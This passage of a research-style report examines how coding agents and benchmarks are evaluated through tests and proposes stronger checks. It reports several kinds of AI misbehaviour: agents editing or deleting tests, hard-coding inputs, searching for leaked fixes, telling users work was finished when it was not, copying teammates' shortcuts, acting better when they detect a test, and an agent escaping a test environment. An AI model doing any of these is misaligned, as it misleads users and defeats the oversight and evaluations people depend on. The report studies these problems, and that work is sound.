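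OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined the opposite error. OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having experts review 1,699 tasks. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers do the same. Its engineers had audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

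- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the issue did not mention. One test for the code-checking tool Pylint imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution failed if its author had chosen any other name.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One task in the mathematics library SymPy described a single bug, but the tests came from a change that fixed three.
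- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3, and it amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. OpenAI did not audit the easier tasks, so the total could be higher.

When a test requires a name that the issue doesn't state, τ, the chance that a correct program passes, is close to zero for a model that works from the issue alone. A model that has memorized the developers' code can still pass. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter called `edit_only` around version 4.1. The tests required this parameter, but the issue did not clearly request it. All the models OpenAI probed, including ones from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the developers' fix or exact details of the issue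 for some tasks. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) reports that a second audit found about 30% of the public tasks to be broken. Ganhotra, who also worked on the study of 449 issues, criticises OpenAI for not publishing its verdict on each task. According to OpenAI, the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months by the time of the audit. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%, so at least ten points of that 80.3% must have come from broken tasks. The Decoder reports that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

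Accepting faulty patches and rejecting working ones may partly cancel in an overall score, but not for a single patch. If developers use the same tests as a training reward, a patch that crashes on a numeric password receives full reward, and a working Pylint fix receives none because it has the wrong function name.

### What AgentSWE measured

Radar Digital's *AI agents fail unseen tests, AgentSWE reveals* (October 2026) reported that AI systems with scores above 90 averaged 9.9 on unseen tests. The numbers are right, but they come from an unusual kind of test and a minority of the attempts.

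Wang and colleagues set ten tasks in which a coding agent had to build a complete AI agent from a written description, for jobs such as translating scientific PDFs or proving theorems. Five models attempted each task, for a total of 50 runs. The coding agent could see two example cases and submit up to ten versions for feedback. The researchers then froze the result and ran it on six new cases. An LLM judge, rather than unit tests, scored the output from 0 to 100 against a list of requirements, and an agent that crashed or ran out of time scored zero. The 11 runs that finished with at least 90 on the examples averaged 9.9 on the new cases.

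Overfitting explains only part of this drop. The new cases were designed to cover requirements that the examples left out, so a builder could fail by not implementing everything in the description. Many of the agents also failed before the judge could score anything. Across all runs, 58% of recorded executions on new cases failed a basic validity check.

The average for all 50 runs was 11.2, so the 39 runs with lower scores on the examples averaged about 11.6. A score above 90 therefore did not predict that an agent would do better than the others on new cases. For anyone relying on the examples, this is a more serious problem than the fall from 90 to 9.9, since a harder set of cases could lower every score without changing the agents' ranking.

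Another part of AgentSWE gives a cleaner measurement because the visible and held-out cases came from the same pool. In 25 runs, builders improved a working agent. The chosen versions gained an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the held-out ones. Wang and colleagues found code fitted to the visible cases in 14 of these runs. Luck in the selection probably also contributed, since in 19 runs the chosen version beat the runner-up by at most one solved case.

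Giving the builders more examples did not reliably raise their scores. Wang and colleagues gave them zero, one, two or four examples on two of the tasks, with three runs for each number. For PDF translation, the average score on new cases was 0 without examples, 34.3 with two and 33.2 with four. For turning documents into slides, the corresponding averages were 4.2, 33.5 and 15.2. Scores varied widely between runs, so the drop from two examples to four may be due to chance. The builders seem to have learned something essential from the first two examples, such as the expected form of the output, and little from the next two.

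### Is the gap shrinking?

Cuadron and Gupta (2026) provide the best recent evidence in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They took 280 sequences of 20 consecutive changes each from 140 Python projects and turned each change into a written request. An agent worked through the requests in order, building on its own earlier code, and submitted its work when it considered a request finished. Hidden tests then checked the code, but the agent did not learn the result. The table shows results for three Claude models released within four months of each other.

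| Model | Release | Requests completed when no earlier one was still failing | All requests completed | Whole sequences completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 90.7% | 66.2% | 39.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 95.8% | 80.8% | 61.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 96.5% | 84.0% | 66.7% |

On sound code, the share of requests that an agent submitted as finished but got wrong fell from 9.3% to 3.5%. OpenAI's models also improved, but by less, from 71.8% of all requests for GPT-5.6-sol to 75.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

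Passing tests that the agent wrote itself was still weak evidence that its code was correct. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents relied on these tests when submitting work, although the tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. For nearly every model, the most common mistake was breaking something the request had not mentioned, which an agent's tests for the new feature would be unlikely to catch. Requests that started from broken code also failed about twice as often as those that started from sound code, and agents seldom repaired the earlier fault.

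These results show that current models make fewer undetected mistakes on clearly described changes, but not that tests have become better at catching the mistakes that remain. Cuadron and Gupta measured how often agents finished requests correctly. Ahmed and colleagues measured how often patches that passed one test failed another, and none of the newer studies repeats that measurement. Iyengar found that a stronger model's wrong programs are more likely to pass, which suggests that one rate could improve while the other gets worse. Memorized code may also have helped the models, since three of the Claude models, including Opus 5.5, could reproduce 14% to 19% of sampled code changes almost word for word. Cuadron and Gupta found no measurable advantage from this, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule one out.

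The gap remains wide when the visible cases cover only a small part of the task. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol build the database agent three times. Two of the agents scored 99 on the visible examples but 11.0 and 6.5 on new requests. The same model completed 71.8% of the requests in Cuadron and Gupta's study.

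## Passing the tests without doing the task

Test gaming is older than coding agents. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected 32 anecdotes about evolutionary searches that surprised the researchers running them. One anecdote covers three experiments in which GenProg satisfied its fitness function without repairing the program:

| What the researchers wanted | What the fitness function checked | What GenProg produced |
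|---|---|---|
| A program that sorts numbers correctly | Whether the output was in order | A program that always returned an empty list |
| Output that matches a target | The difference between the output and a target stored in a file | A program that deleted the target files |
| A repaired program that doesn't run out of control | How much processor time the program used | Programs that slept forever |

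MIT Lincoln Labs ran the sorting experiment. Its tests checked the order of the output but not its contents, so an empty list passed.

In the experiment with the target files, the candidate programs could access the files used to score them. The scoring code gave a perfect score when the files were missing, so when one program deleted them, every other candidate got a perfect score too, including many broken programs. The PHP patches that crashed their own test script passed for a similar reason.

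The limit on processor time was a stand-in for a limit on running time. The two usually agree, but a sleeping program uses almost no processor time however long it runs.

Lehman and colleagues report that in all three cases researchers eventually got properly repaired programs by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour. They note that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than achieving the goal. A single early exit can make a sorting function return an empty list, whereas a real repair may need several edits in the right places. The anecdotes do not show how often this happens, because the organisers asked for surprises and chose the best of 90 submissions. Qi and colleagues provide better evidence that such shortcuts were common, having found that most of GenProg's plausible patches amounted to deleting code.

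### How language models game tests

A coding agent can special-case the test inputs, as the database script did when it searched requests for phrases from the examples. An agent can also alter the tests, for instance by changing an expected answer or removing a failing test, which has much the same effect as deleting GenProg's target files.

Agents can also find an answer instead of deriving it. When NIST, the US standards institute, evaluated AI agents on SWE-bench Verified, it gave some of them internet access so they could install the software the tasks require. Some agents used it to look up newer versions of the code, which already contained the fix. GenProg could not have done this, because its edits only rearrange the program it is repairing.

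### Tests that contradict the request

It is often hard to tell from a passing program whether the model gamed the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tests that no correct program can pass. For example, the request might be for a function that identifies prime numbers, while a test requires the function to report that 7 is not prime. The chance that a correct program passes (τ in the earlier notation) is zero, so every program that passes violates the request.

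ImpossibleBench adapted 103 programming contest problems and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, making two versions of each. In one, an LLM changed the expected answer of a single test. In the other, it added a test that contradicted an existing one, so that the same call had to give two different results. The models could read and edit the tests, but were instructed not to change them, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty test. They could submit up to ten times and received feedback on failures.

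GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed test and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the contest problems with one changed test. A model might reasonably assume that a single odd test reflects what the user wants, which could explain part of the 76%. This explanation is much less plausible for the contradictory tests, which require different results from the same call.

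On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder gamed the tests mostly by editing them, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including code that changed how the program compares two values.

The instructions had a large effect. The table shows the share of tasks with contradictory tests that two OpenAI models passed.

| Tasks | Instructions | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
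| Contest problems | Follow the specification and don't modify the tests | 92% | over 85% |
| Contest problems | Also stop and explain if a test is faulty | 1% | 33% |
| SWE-bench | Stop and explain if a test is faulty | 54% | 49% |
| SWE-bench | The same, with a set phrase that ends the task and calls for a person | 9% | 12% |

The set phrase helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. It may have helped with GPT-5 and o3 because, without it, a model that had correctly objected to a test still received messages saying its submission had failed. Averaged over all the models, allowing repeated submissions raised the pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but also the cheating rate on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%.

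Pressure from users can have a similar effect. *Chasing the Public Score* (2026) describes 34 machine learning tasks in which a simulated user repeatedly asked an agent to improve a visible score. In 403 of 1,326 runs (30%), the agent raised that score through a shortcut that did not improve its score on a hidden evaluation.

ImpossibleBench measures how models behave when given tests they cannot pass honestly, so the 54% figure does not estimate how often they cheat in ordinary use. Requests and tests do sometimes conflict in practice, though. OpenAI's audit found serious flaws in at least 16% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, including tests that required names or features not mentioned in the request.

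### Searching for the answer to hard problems

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) looked for gaming on problems that could be solved honestly. The 20 tasks, none of them part of a public benchmark, came from three large open-source projects: the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Eight models from Chinese developers attempted each task three times, and Gui ran Claude Opus 4.8 separately as a baseline. The agents could read the code and plan a fix, but they could not edit the code.

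Gui had blocked internet access and removed later versions of the code from the project's history, so the study counts attempts to find the answer, not successes. Nearly every model made such attempts, typically searching the project's history or the rest of the machine for the finished fix after honest work had stalled. In one run, a model recalled that the official version contained a fix and tried to download it. After every attempt failed, it worked out a fix from the code.

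The only two tasks on which no model tried to cheat were correcting a malformed email address and adding a file type to a list, both among the easiest by Gui's measure. Claude Opus 4.8 did nothing that Gui considered cheating. Its one flagged action was inspecting installed software during a task about a broken build, where that was part of the job. Gui did not test OpenAI's models.

Some of this behaviour would be welcome in ordinary work. A programmer with a bug in the Linux kernel should check whether someone has already fixed it. Looking for an existing fix defeats the purpose only when the task is meant to test or train the ability to derive one, and Gui does not report that the models were told this. Gui suggests that the models learned the habit during reinforcement learning in environments that leaked answers. This is plausible, since a reward for passing tests would reinforce a copied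 fix as strongly as an original one, but the study did not examine how developers trained the models.

In ImpossibleBench, by contrast, models cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easy. The two results are compatible. A model that could solve one of Gui's problems did not need to look for the answer. In ImpossibleBench, a correct program cannot pass the impossible tests however easy the original task was, and a model that analyzes the code well can more easily find a way around them.

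### Overstated success in real sessions

Both experiments used tasks chosen to encourage cheating. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) instead examined about 8,600 real sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from programmers at Transluce, the research organisation that published the study. An LLM checked each session for overselling, in which the agent made its work sound more complete or certain than it was. A case counted as severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences.

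Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of the public sessions (about 86 of 4,788) and 0.1% of Transluce's own (about 4 of 3,627). In one public session, an agent had to update a set of tests. It deleted one it could not get to pass, mentioned the deletion in its reasoning, and then told the user it had converted the tests.

These percentages measure overselling rather than test gaming. Overselling includes many other false or exaggerated statements, and it excludes cases where an agent games a test and openly admits it. The rate can also vary greatly with who is using the agents, which models they use and what for, as the gap between the two sets of sessions shows. Even so, 1.8% is far below the rates in the experiments, probably because most real tasks have an honest solution that the agent can find.

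### Whether agents copy one another's shortcuts

Agents increasingly build on each other's code, so one agent's shortcut may influence the next. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments at Harvard Business School with 20,111 agents, counting each session as an agent. Most used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received an ImpossibleBench contest problem with a faulty test and a rule against special-casing inputs or altering tests. An agent could obey the rule by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the problem.

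When agents worked alone, 7% broke the rule. In teams, each agent could also open a record of its teammates' earlier submissions. Software had labelled each submission accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected otherwise. Of the agents that saw an accepted shortcut in the record, 94% broke the rule, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Live teammates produced those records, so the comparison may exaggerate the effect of copying. A problem on which one agent found a shortcut was probably one on which others would have found it too. Vaid therefore also planted accepted shortcuts in the record and varied their number:

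| Model | No accepted shortcut | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted shortcut.

An accepted shortcut could influence an agent by showing it how to pass or by suggesting that the team allows the method. Vaid found evidence for both. Vaid told 68 single agents that passing code would be accepted, and 30 of them broke the rule, although they had no example to copy. Of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not told this, only 4 broke it. The example itself probably had an influence too, because 34% of agents still broke the rule after seeing a shortcut that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected.

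Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, tried something similar in a small code project and saw no copying. The project had a function that adds sales tax. Two tests implied a rate of 15%, but a third expected an input of 100 to give 116 instead of 115, so the function could pass all three only by treating 100 as a special case. In some runs, the project already contained a special case for another input, with a comment saying that someone had approved it. Anthropic's coding agent didn't add a special case for 100 in any of 200 runs, nor did it remove the old special case in any of the 80 runs that had one.

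Mawer concludes that agents learn to cheat more from a project's rules for accepting work than from old shortcuts in its code. A simpler explanation is the choice of models. Mawer tested only Claude models, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and Vaid's Claude model did not copy shortcuts either. However, this does not seem to be a fixed difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Vaid reports that Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied shortcuts from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

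The influence can also extend to a new problem. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted shortcut earlier in the same conversation broke the rule, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The effect therefore came mostly from the text of the conversation, and the model's weights did not change.

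Training does change a model's weights, so gaming learned in training could last longer and spread more widely. Vaid cites evidence that a model can carry the habit over to unrelated tasks, including Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking in its own training environments. According to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), an Anthropic study from August 2026 found that models which had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

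### Do the newest models cheat less?

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, wrote in TechRadar on 6 December that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The claim appears to come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of safety benchmarks that the AI security company launched on 1 December. One benchmark measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. Some of the results for the 20 models are:

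| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest cheating rates. Small differences among them mean little, since a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have a rate of 4%. The benchmark covers more than test gaming. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a file that another team was still using.

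Earlier results pointed the other way. *Chasing the Public Score* reports that stronger models exploited the visible score more often, with a rank correlation of 0.77. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that all five models in a UK government test had cheated on cybersecurity tasks. The same month, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Greater ability alone does not seem to reduce gaming, so the low rates for some recent models are probably due more to how their developers trained them.

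The low rates may also partly reflect models behaving better when they know someone is testing them. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on an unfinished benchmark of tasks that tempt models to cheat, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. In one environment, adding a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

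Fable 5.2 exploited an unintended flaw in the scoring method for a task from an ordinary coding benchmark. peralice calls the results, from only a couple of days' work, very tentative, but they suggest that Fable 5.2 has improved most on tasks that look like tests of honesty, and that its rate in ordinary work could be higher than Gray Swan's 4.1%.

### Whether a search can cheat

Someone who cheats normally knows what the task is and breaks a rule they could have followed. GenProg had no description of the task, so only the score could distinguish an empty list from a sorted one. Lehman and colleagues compare evolution to a lawyer who finds a loophole, satisfying the letter of the law and ignoring its spirit, though a lawyer can tell the two apart. The empty list was a valid solution to the task as the fitness function defined it, so the mistake was in the fitness function the researchers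 had chosen.

Even behaviour that looks like deliberate deception can arise without understanding. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Charles Ofria, who also worked on the EQU study, with similar self-copying programs called digital organisms. Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so the system tested each mutant separately and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent.

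The copying rate rose anyway. The separate test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. Any mutant that happened to stay idle on them survived to leave descendants that did the same. After Ofria varied the inputs, organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, so some of them passed the test by chance.

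An LLM is given a description of the task, and its behaviour changes with the wording. Asking GPT-5 to stop if it found the tests faulty cut its cheating on the contest problems from 92% to 1%, with the same tests. GenProg had no task description, so wording could not have affected it. "Cheating" is therefore a more accurate word when a model breaks a rule stated in its instructions than it was for the evolutionary cases.

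Passing a test that contradicts the request does not prove that a model intended to cheat. In one ImpossibleBench run, Claude Opus 4.1 followed such a test and said that this kept the software compatible with older code. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

An LLM that knows the intended goal can also reply that a test has the wrong expected answer. PushGP searches blindly and can only produce programs, so given such a test it will keep going until it finds a program that fits the mistake or runs out of generations.

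## Stronger signals than a fixed test suite

Many of the wrong programs described so far passed because they could interfere with the tests or because the tests checked too little. Developers can prevent interference by restricting access. Checking more is harder, because every new check needs an oracle and can only catch the errors that its oracle recognises.

### Protected and held-out tests

Developers can protect tests by keeping the expected answers where candidate programs cannot reach them and restoring the original test files before each scoring run. This would have stopped GenProg's candidates from deleting the target files. These measures need no new oracle, but they don't strengthen weak checks. A libtiff patch that did nothing and returned 0 would still pass. An agent that can read the tests but not edit them can still copy the answers into its code.

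Held-out tests prevent copying and expose test overfitting. They need the same kind of oracle as ordinary tests, so somebody has to work out the correct answers for the extra cases. They also miss whatever their author overlooked. If one person writes both suites for a sorting function and forgets to test repeated numbers, a function that loses duplicates will pass both.

Held-out tests become less reliable if their results guide the search. Suppose a wrong program that passes the visible tests has a 5% chance of also passing the held-out ones. A single check is then fairly reliable. But suppose a developer repeats the search whenever a program fails the held-out tests. If the search produces 20 wrong programs whose results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

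Held-out test scores also become less reliable when they are used to choose among programs. Suppose 20 programs each give the right answer on 80% of all inputs. On 100 held-out tests, their scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and the highest score will be about 87% on average. The program with that score would get about 80% on a new set of tests.

More detailed feedback makes tests less useful as a check sooner. If an agent learns that its function failed on [2, 1, 2], it can fix that case, but passing that test is then no longer independent evidence that the function is correct. The safest practice is to use held-out tests once, at the end, and write new ones for the next round. Down-sampling is no substitute, because it leaves most of the tests out of any one generation but the search still uses nearly all of them over a full run.

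### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how well a suite detects faults. A tool makes copies of a program, plants one small fault in each, and runs the suite on every copy. Testers call the altered copies mutants, and score the suite by

mutation score = mutants detected / (mutants planted − equivalent mutants)

An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original, so no test could detect it.

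Here is a corrected version of the sorting function from the start of the report:

```
def sort_list(xs):
    if not xs:
        return []
    pivot = xs[0]
    smaller = [x for x in xs[1:] if x < pivot]
    larger = [x for x in xs[1:] if x >= pivot]
    return sort_list(smaller) + [pivot] + sort_list(larger)
```

The table shows which of five planted faults each of three test suites detects. The weakest suite runs the function on [3, 1, 2] and checks only that the output is in ascending order. The second checks for exact answers on the original four inputs ([], [5], [3, 1, 2] and [9, -4, 0, 7]). The third adds the input [2, 4, 3, 2] to the second suite.

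| Planted fault | Order check only | Four exact tests | Five exact tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change >= to >, which loses duplicates | missed | missed | detected |
| Change < to <=, which adds extra duplicates | missed | missed | detected |
| Return "larger" without sorting it | missed | missed | detected |
| Leave out the pivot, so the output is always empty | missed | detected | detected |
| Put the larger numbers first | detected | detected | detected |
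| Mutation score | 20% | 40% | 100% |

All three suites cover every line and branch. The three surviving mutants also show the tester which inputs to add, namely lists with repeated numbers and lists with unsorted numbers above the pivot. A sixth mutant, which changes "return []" to "return xs", would be equivalent to the original program, because xs is already empty at that point.

Mutation testing reduces the risk of relying on a suite that executes code without checking its effects, as libtiff's did. However, it counts a mutant as faulty if it behaves differently from the current program, even if that program is wrong. If the function already loses duplicates, a tool that records its current output will write a test expecting [1, 2] from [2, 1, 2]. Mutation testing also does little to reveal missing features, since there is no code to mutate.

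*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) used planted faults to generate tests. An LLM altered code from Meta's apps to introduce bugs resembling past privacy faults, then wrote tests that passed on the real code and failed on the altered copy. From 10,795 classes (units of code), the system produced 571 tests. A tool that kept only tests that raised coverage would have discarded 277 of them, because they executed no new lines.

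An earlier Meta tool that aimed for coverage wrote tests for 32% of the classes but detected only 2.4% of the planted faults. The new system wrote tests for about 5% of the classes and detected 15% of the faults. The comparison favours the new system because it targeted those particular faults, but the results still show that higher coverage would not have caught most of them.

In about a quarter of the 381 mutants that Foster and colleagues inspected, the LLM had planted no fault and had only added a comment, such as a note about introducing a bug by skipping a check. They now strip out added comments before testing whether a mutant differs from the original.

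*Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reports mutation scores of about 89% on two sets of Java programs. These scores are good evidence that the tests catch small planted faults, but weaker evidence that they catch the mistakes LLMs make, which may come from misunderstanding the task rather than writing one wrong symbol.

*Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, by Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta, distinguishes hardening tests, which pass on the current code and guard against later changes, from catching tests, which fail on a newly proposed change and may reveal a bug in it. Most test generators produce hardening tests, which cannot find a bug that the code already has. Catching tests can, but someone has to decide whether each failure comes from a bug in the code or a mistake in the test.

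### Three ways to test a sort

Writing an exact answer for every input limits how many inputs anyone can test. Property-based testing instead checks statements that are true of every correct output, on inputs that the computer generates. For a sorting function, it might look like this:

```
for i in range(1000):
    xs = [random.randint(0, 9) for j in range(10)]
    ys = sort_list(xs)
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(ys, ys[1:]))
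    assert Counter(ys) == Counter(xs)
```

Each round makes a list of ten random digits and sorts it. The last two lines check that the output is in ascending order and that it contains each number as often as the input did. These two properties are the oracle, and together they specify sorting completely.

The choice of inputs matters as much as the choice of properties. Ten random digits contain a repeat 99.96% of the time, so the function that loses duplicates would fail almost immediately. With random 32-bit integers, repeats are so rare that the function would almost certainly pass all 1,000 rounds.

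Differential testing runs two implementations on the same inputs and compares their outputs, using the second implementation as the oracle. For example, a tester can check that sort_list(xs) equals Python's built-in sorted(xs) without stating any properties. This method misses any mistake that both versions share, which is a serious risk if the same LLM wrote both. When the outputs differ, it doesn't show which one is wrong. New software often has no second implementation.

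Fuzz testing runs a program on many random or slightly altered inputs and looks for crashes, endless loops and memory errors. Its oracle is the general rule that programs should not fail in these ways, so the tester doesn't need to know any right answers. It would not detect the error in a function that wrongly returned [1, 2] for [2, 1, 2] without crashing.

But fuzzing could find a fault that the property-based test above would miss because it uses lists of only ten digits. Given 2,000 different numbers already in order, even the corrected function calls itself about 2,000 levels deep, which exceeds Python's default limit of 1,000 and crashes the program. A fuzzer would find this fault only if it tried long lists that were nearly in order.

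### Generated tests for repair tools

Generated tests are hard to use in automatic repair because the program that would supply the expected answers contains a bug. *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an addition function that subtracts if its first number is 10. A tool that records the function's current behaviour would generate a correct test for 5 + 5, with 10 as the expected answer. For 10 + 8, the expected answer would be 2, and a patch could pass that test only by keeping the bug.

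They tried to remove such tests by looking for contradictions. Their method added generated tests one at a time to the developers' own. After each addition, it ran the repair system Nopol, which derives a patch from the constraints that the tests impose. If Nopol could no longer find a patch quickly, the method discarded the new test.

Nopol found patches for 42 of 224 bugs in Java programs using the developers' tests alone. Nineteen of these patches broke behaviour that had worked before, and adding generated tests reduced this damage for 16 of the 19. Thirteen of the 42 patches, six of which also broke working behaviour, fixed the bug for only some of the affected inputs. Generated tests made two of these 13 fixes more complete and two less complete.

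The difference arises because the added tests use the old program's output as their oracle. That output is right where the bug has no effect, so it shows what a patch must preserve, but it is wrong where the bug does have an effect and cannot show what a proper fix should do. Yu, Martinez and colleagues found that one wrong patch became correct with the added tests and that the two patches that were already correct stayed correct.

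Better answers would not have solved the whole problem. The researchers judged the 42 patches using expected answers from the developers' fixed programs, but the generated tests still exposed only 26 of the 40 wrong patches. The generated inputs did not reveal the faults in the other 14, which the researchers found by reading the code.

In *Better Test Cases for Better Automated Program Repair* (2017), Yang, Zhikhartsev and colleagues used fuzzing to test patches without needing to know the correct outputs. They generated new inputs for 45 bugs from GenProg's C benchmark and checked for crashes and memory errors. Because the programs had other bugs too, the researchers rejected a patch only if it did worse than the unpatched program on some input.

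This rejected 321 of 427 overfitted patches from GenProg and three other systems, but it led to only one additional correct fix. A search can continue after a wrong patch is rejected, but it reaches a correct patch only if one exists in the search space and the tests reject every wrong patch that comes before it. The rerun of GenProg with stronger tests had hit the same limit. After inspecting by hand, Yang and colleagues estimated that for some bugs up to 40% of the new inputs might have exposed more wrong patches with a better oracle.

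### Evolving tests and programs together

An LLM can write tests from a description of the task, so its expected answers do not have to come from an existing program. They may still be wrong. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoEvo*, had LLMs write both programs and tests, and evolved the two populations in turn. Their system puts programs that pass exactly the same tests into a group and gives each one the score

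√(number of programs in the group) × (number of tests they pass)

The reasoning is that a program can be wrong in more ways than it can be right, so programs that agree with one another and pass many tests are more likely to be correct. The system favours tests that high-scoring programs pass. It also favours tests that only about half of the programs pass, because a test that every program passes doesn't help to choose among them.

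The table shows the results with the model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 80 programming contest problems.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Sample many programs and pick one at random | 44.00% |
| Evolve the programs but not the tests | 51.75% |
| Evolve both (CoCoEvo) | 55.75% |
| Evolve both, favouring tests that more programs fail | 37.00% |

The rule in the last row rewards tests that fail many programs. A test with a wrong expected answer also fails most programs, including correct ones, so faulty tests took over the population, and the result was worse than picking a program at random. Other methods that relied on the LLM's own tests had similar trouble. One that repeatedly repaired programs to satisfy them solved only 20.25% of the problems.

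*BACE* treats every test result as uncertain evidence. Each program and test starts with a 20% probability of being correct, and each result adjusts both. At full weight, passing a newly generated test multiplies the odds that a program is correct by about 1.17, which raises its probability from 20% to 23%. Passing one of the examples in the problem statement, called anchors, multiplies the odds by 5 and raises the probability to 56%. Failing an anchor reduces the program's probability to zero. The probability that an anchor is correct stays fixed, but another test's probability falls if a program rated almost certainly wrong passes it.

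With GPT-5-Mini on 37 hard problems, BACE solved 19 (51.4%) with anchors and 14 (37.8%) without them. A difference of five problems is too small to measure the benefit precisely, but it is consistent with the explanation that, without anchors, programs and tests drift towards agreeing on the wrong answer.

Both systems can converge on a mistake that the LLM makes consistently. Suppose the LLM treats sorting a list as also removing duplicates. Its programs return [1, 2] for [2, 1, 2], and its tests require that answer, so the wrong programs pass and a correct one fails. An anchor exposes the mistake only if its example includes a repeated number. Evolving tests alongside code therefore works well against errors that vary from sample to sample, but it offers little protection against errors that the programs and tests share.

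### Formal proof

A formal proof can cover inputs that no test has tried. It needs a specification written in logic. For a program that returns the larger of two integers x and y, the output o must satisfy

o ≥ x, o ≥ y, and (o = x or o = y)

Błądek, Krawiec and Swan, in *Counterexample-Driven Genetic Programming* (2018), used specifications like this one to guide an evolutionary search. Their system sends promising programs to a solver, software that looks for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. In their example, a program should return the larger of x and y but returns the smaller. The solver finds the counterexample x = −1, y = 0, for which the program returns −1 instead of 0. The system adds this input and its correct answer to the tests. The search stops when the solver proves that a program has no counterexamples.

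The solver alone would be a poor fitness function, because it can only accept or reject a program. The counterexamples allow a gradual score, as in ordinary genetic programming. The search starts with no tests, so every program in the first generation scores zero. A single difficult counterexample can stall the search if the system verifies only programs that pass every test so far. Błądek and colleagues added a setting that also verifies programs that pass only a certain share of the tests. They report that the method reliably produced provably correct programs on 24 problems in integer arithmetic and text handling. It took longer than two leading non-evolutionary methods but found smaller programs.

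A sound solver never passes a program that violates the specification, but the specification may describe the wrong property. Without the condition "o = x or o = y", for example, a program that returns |x| + |y| would also pass.

The main obstacle to formal proof has been the work it takes. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that LLMs are well suited to writing proofs because a small, trusted program called a proof checker will reject any invalid one. An LLM can therefore make many wrong attempts without an invalid proof being accepted. If verification comes to take much less work as a result, Kleppmann argues, developers will be able to verify much more software.

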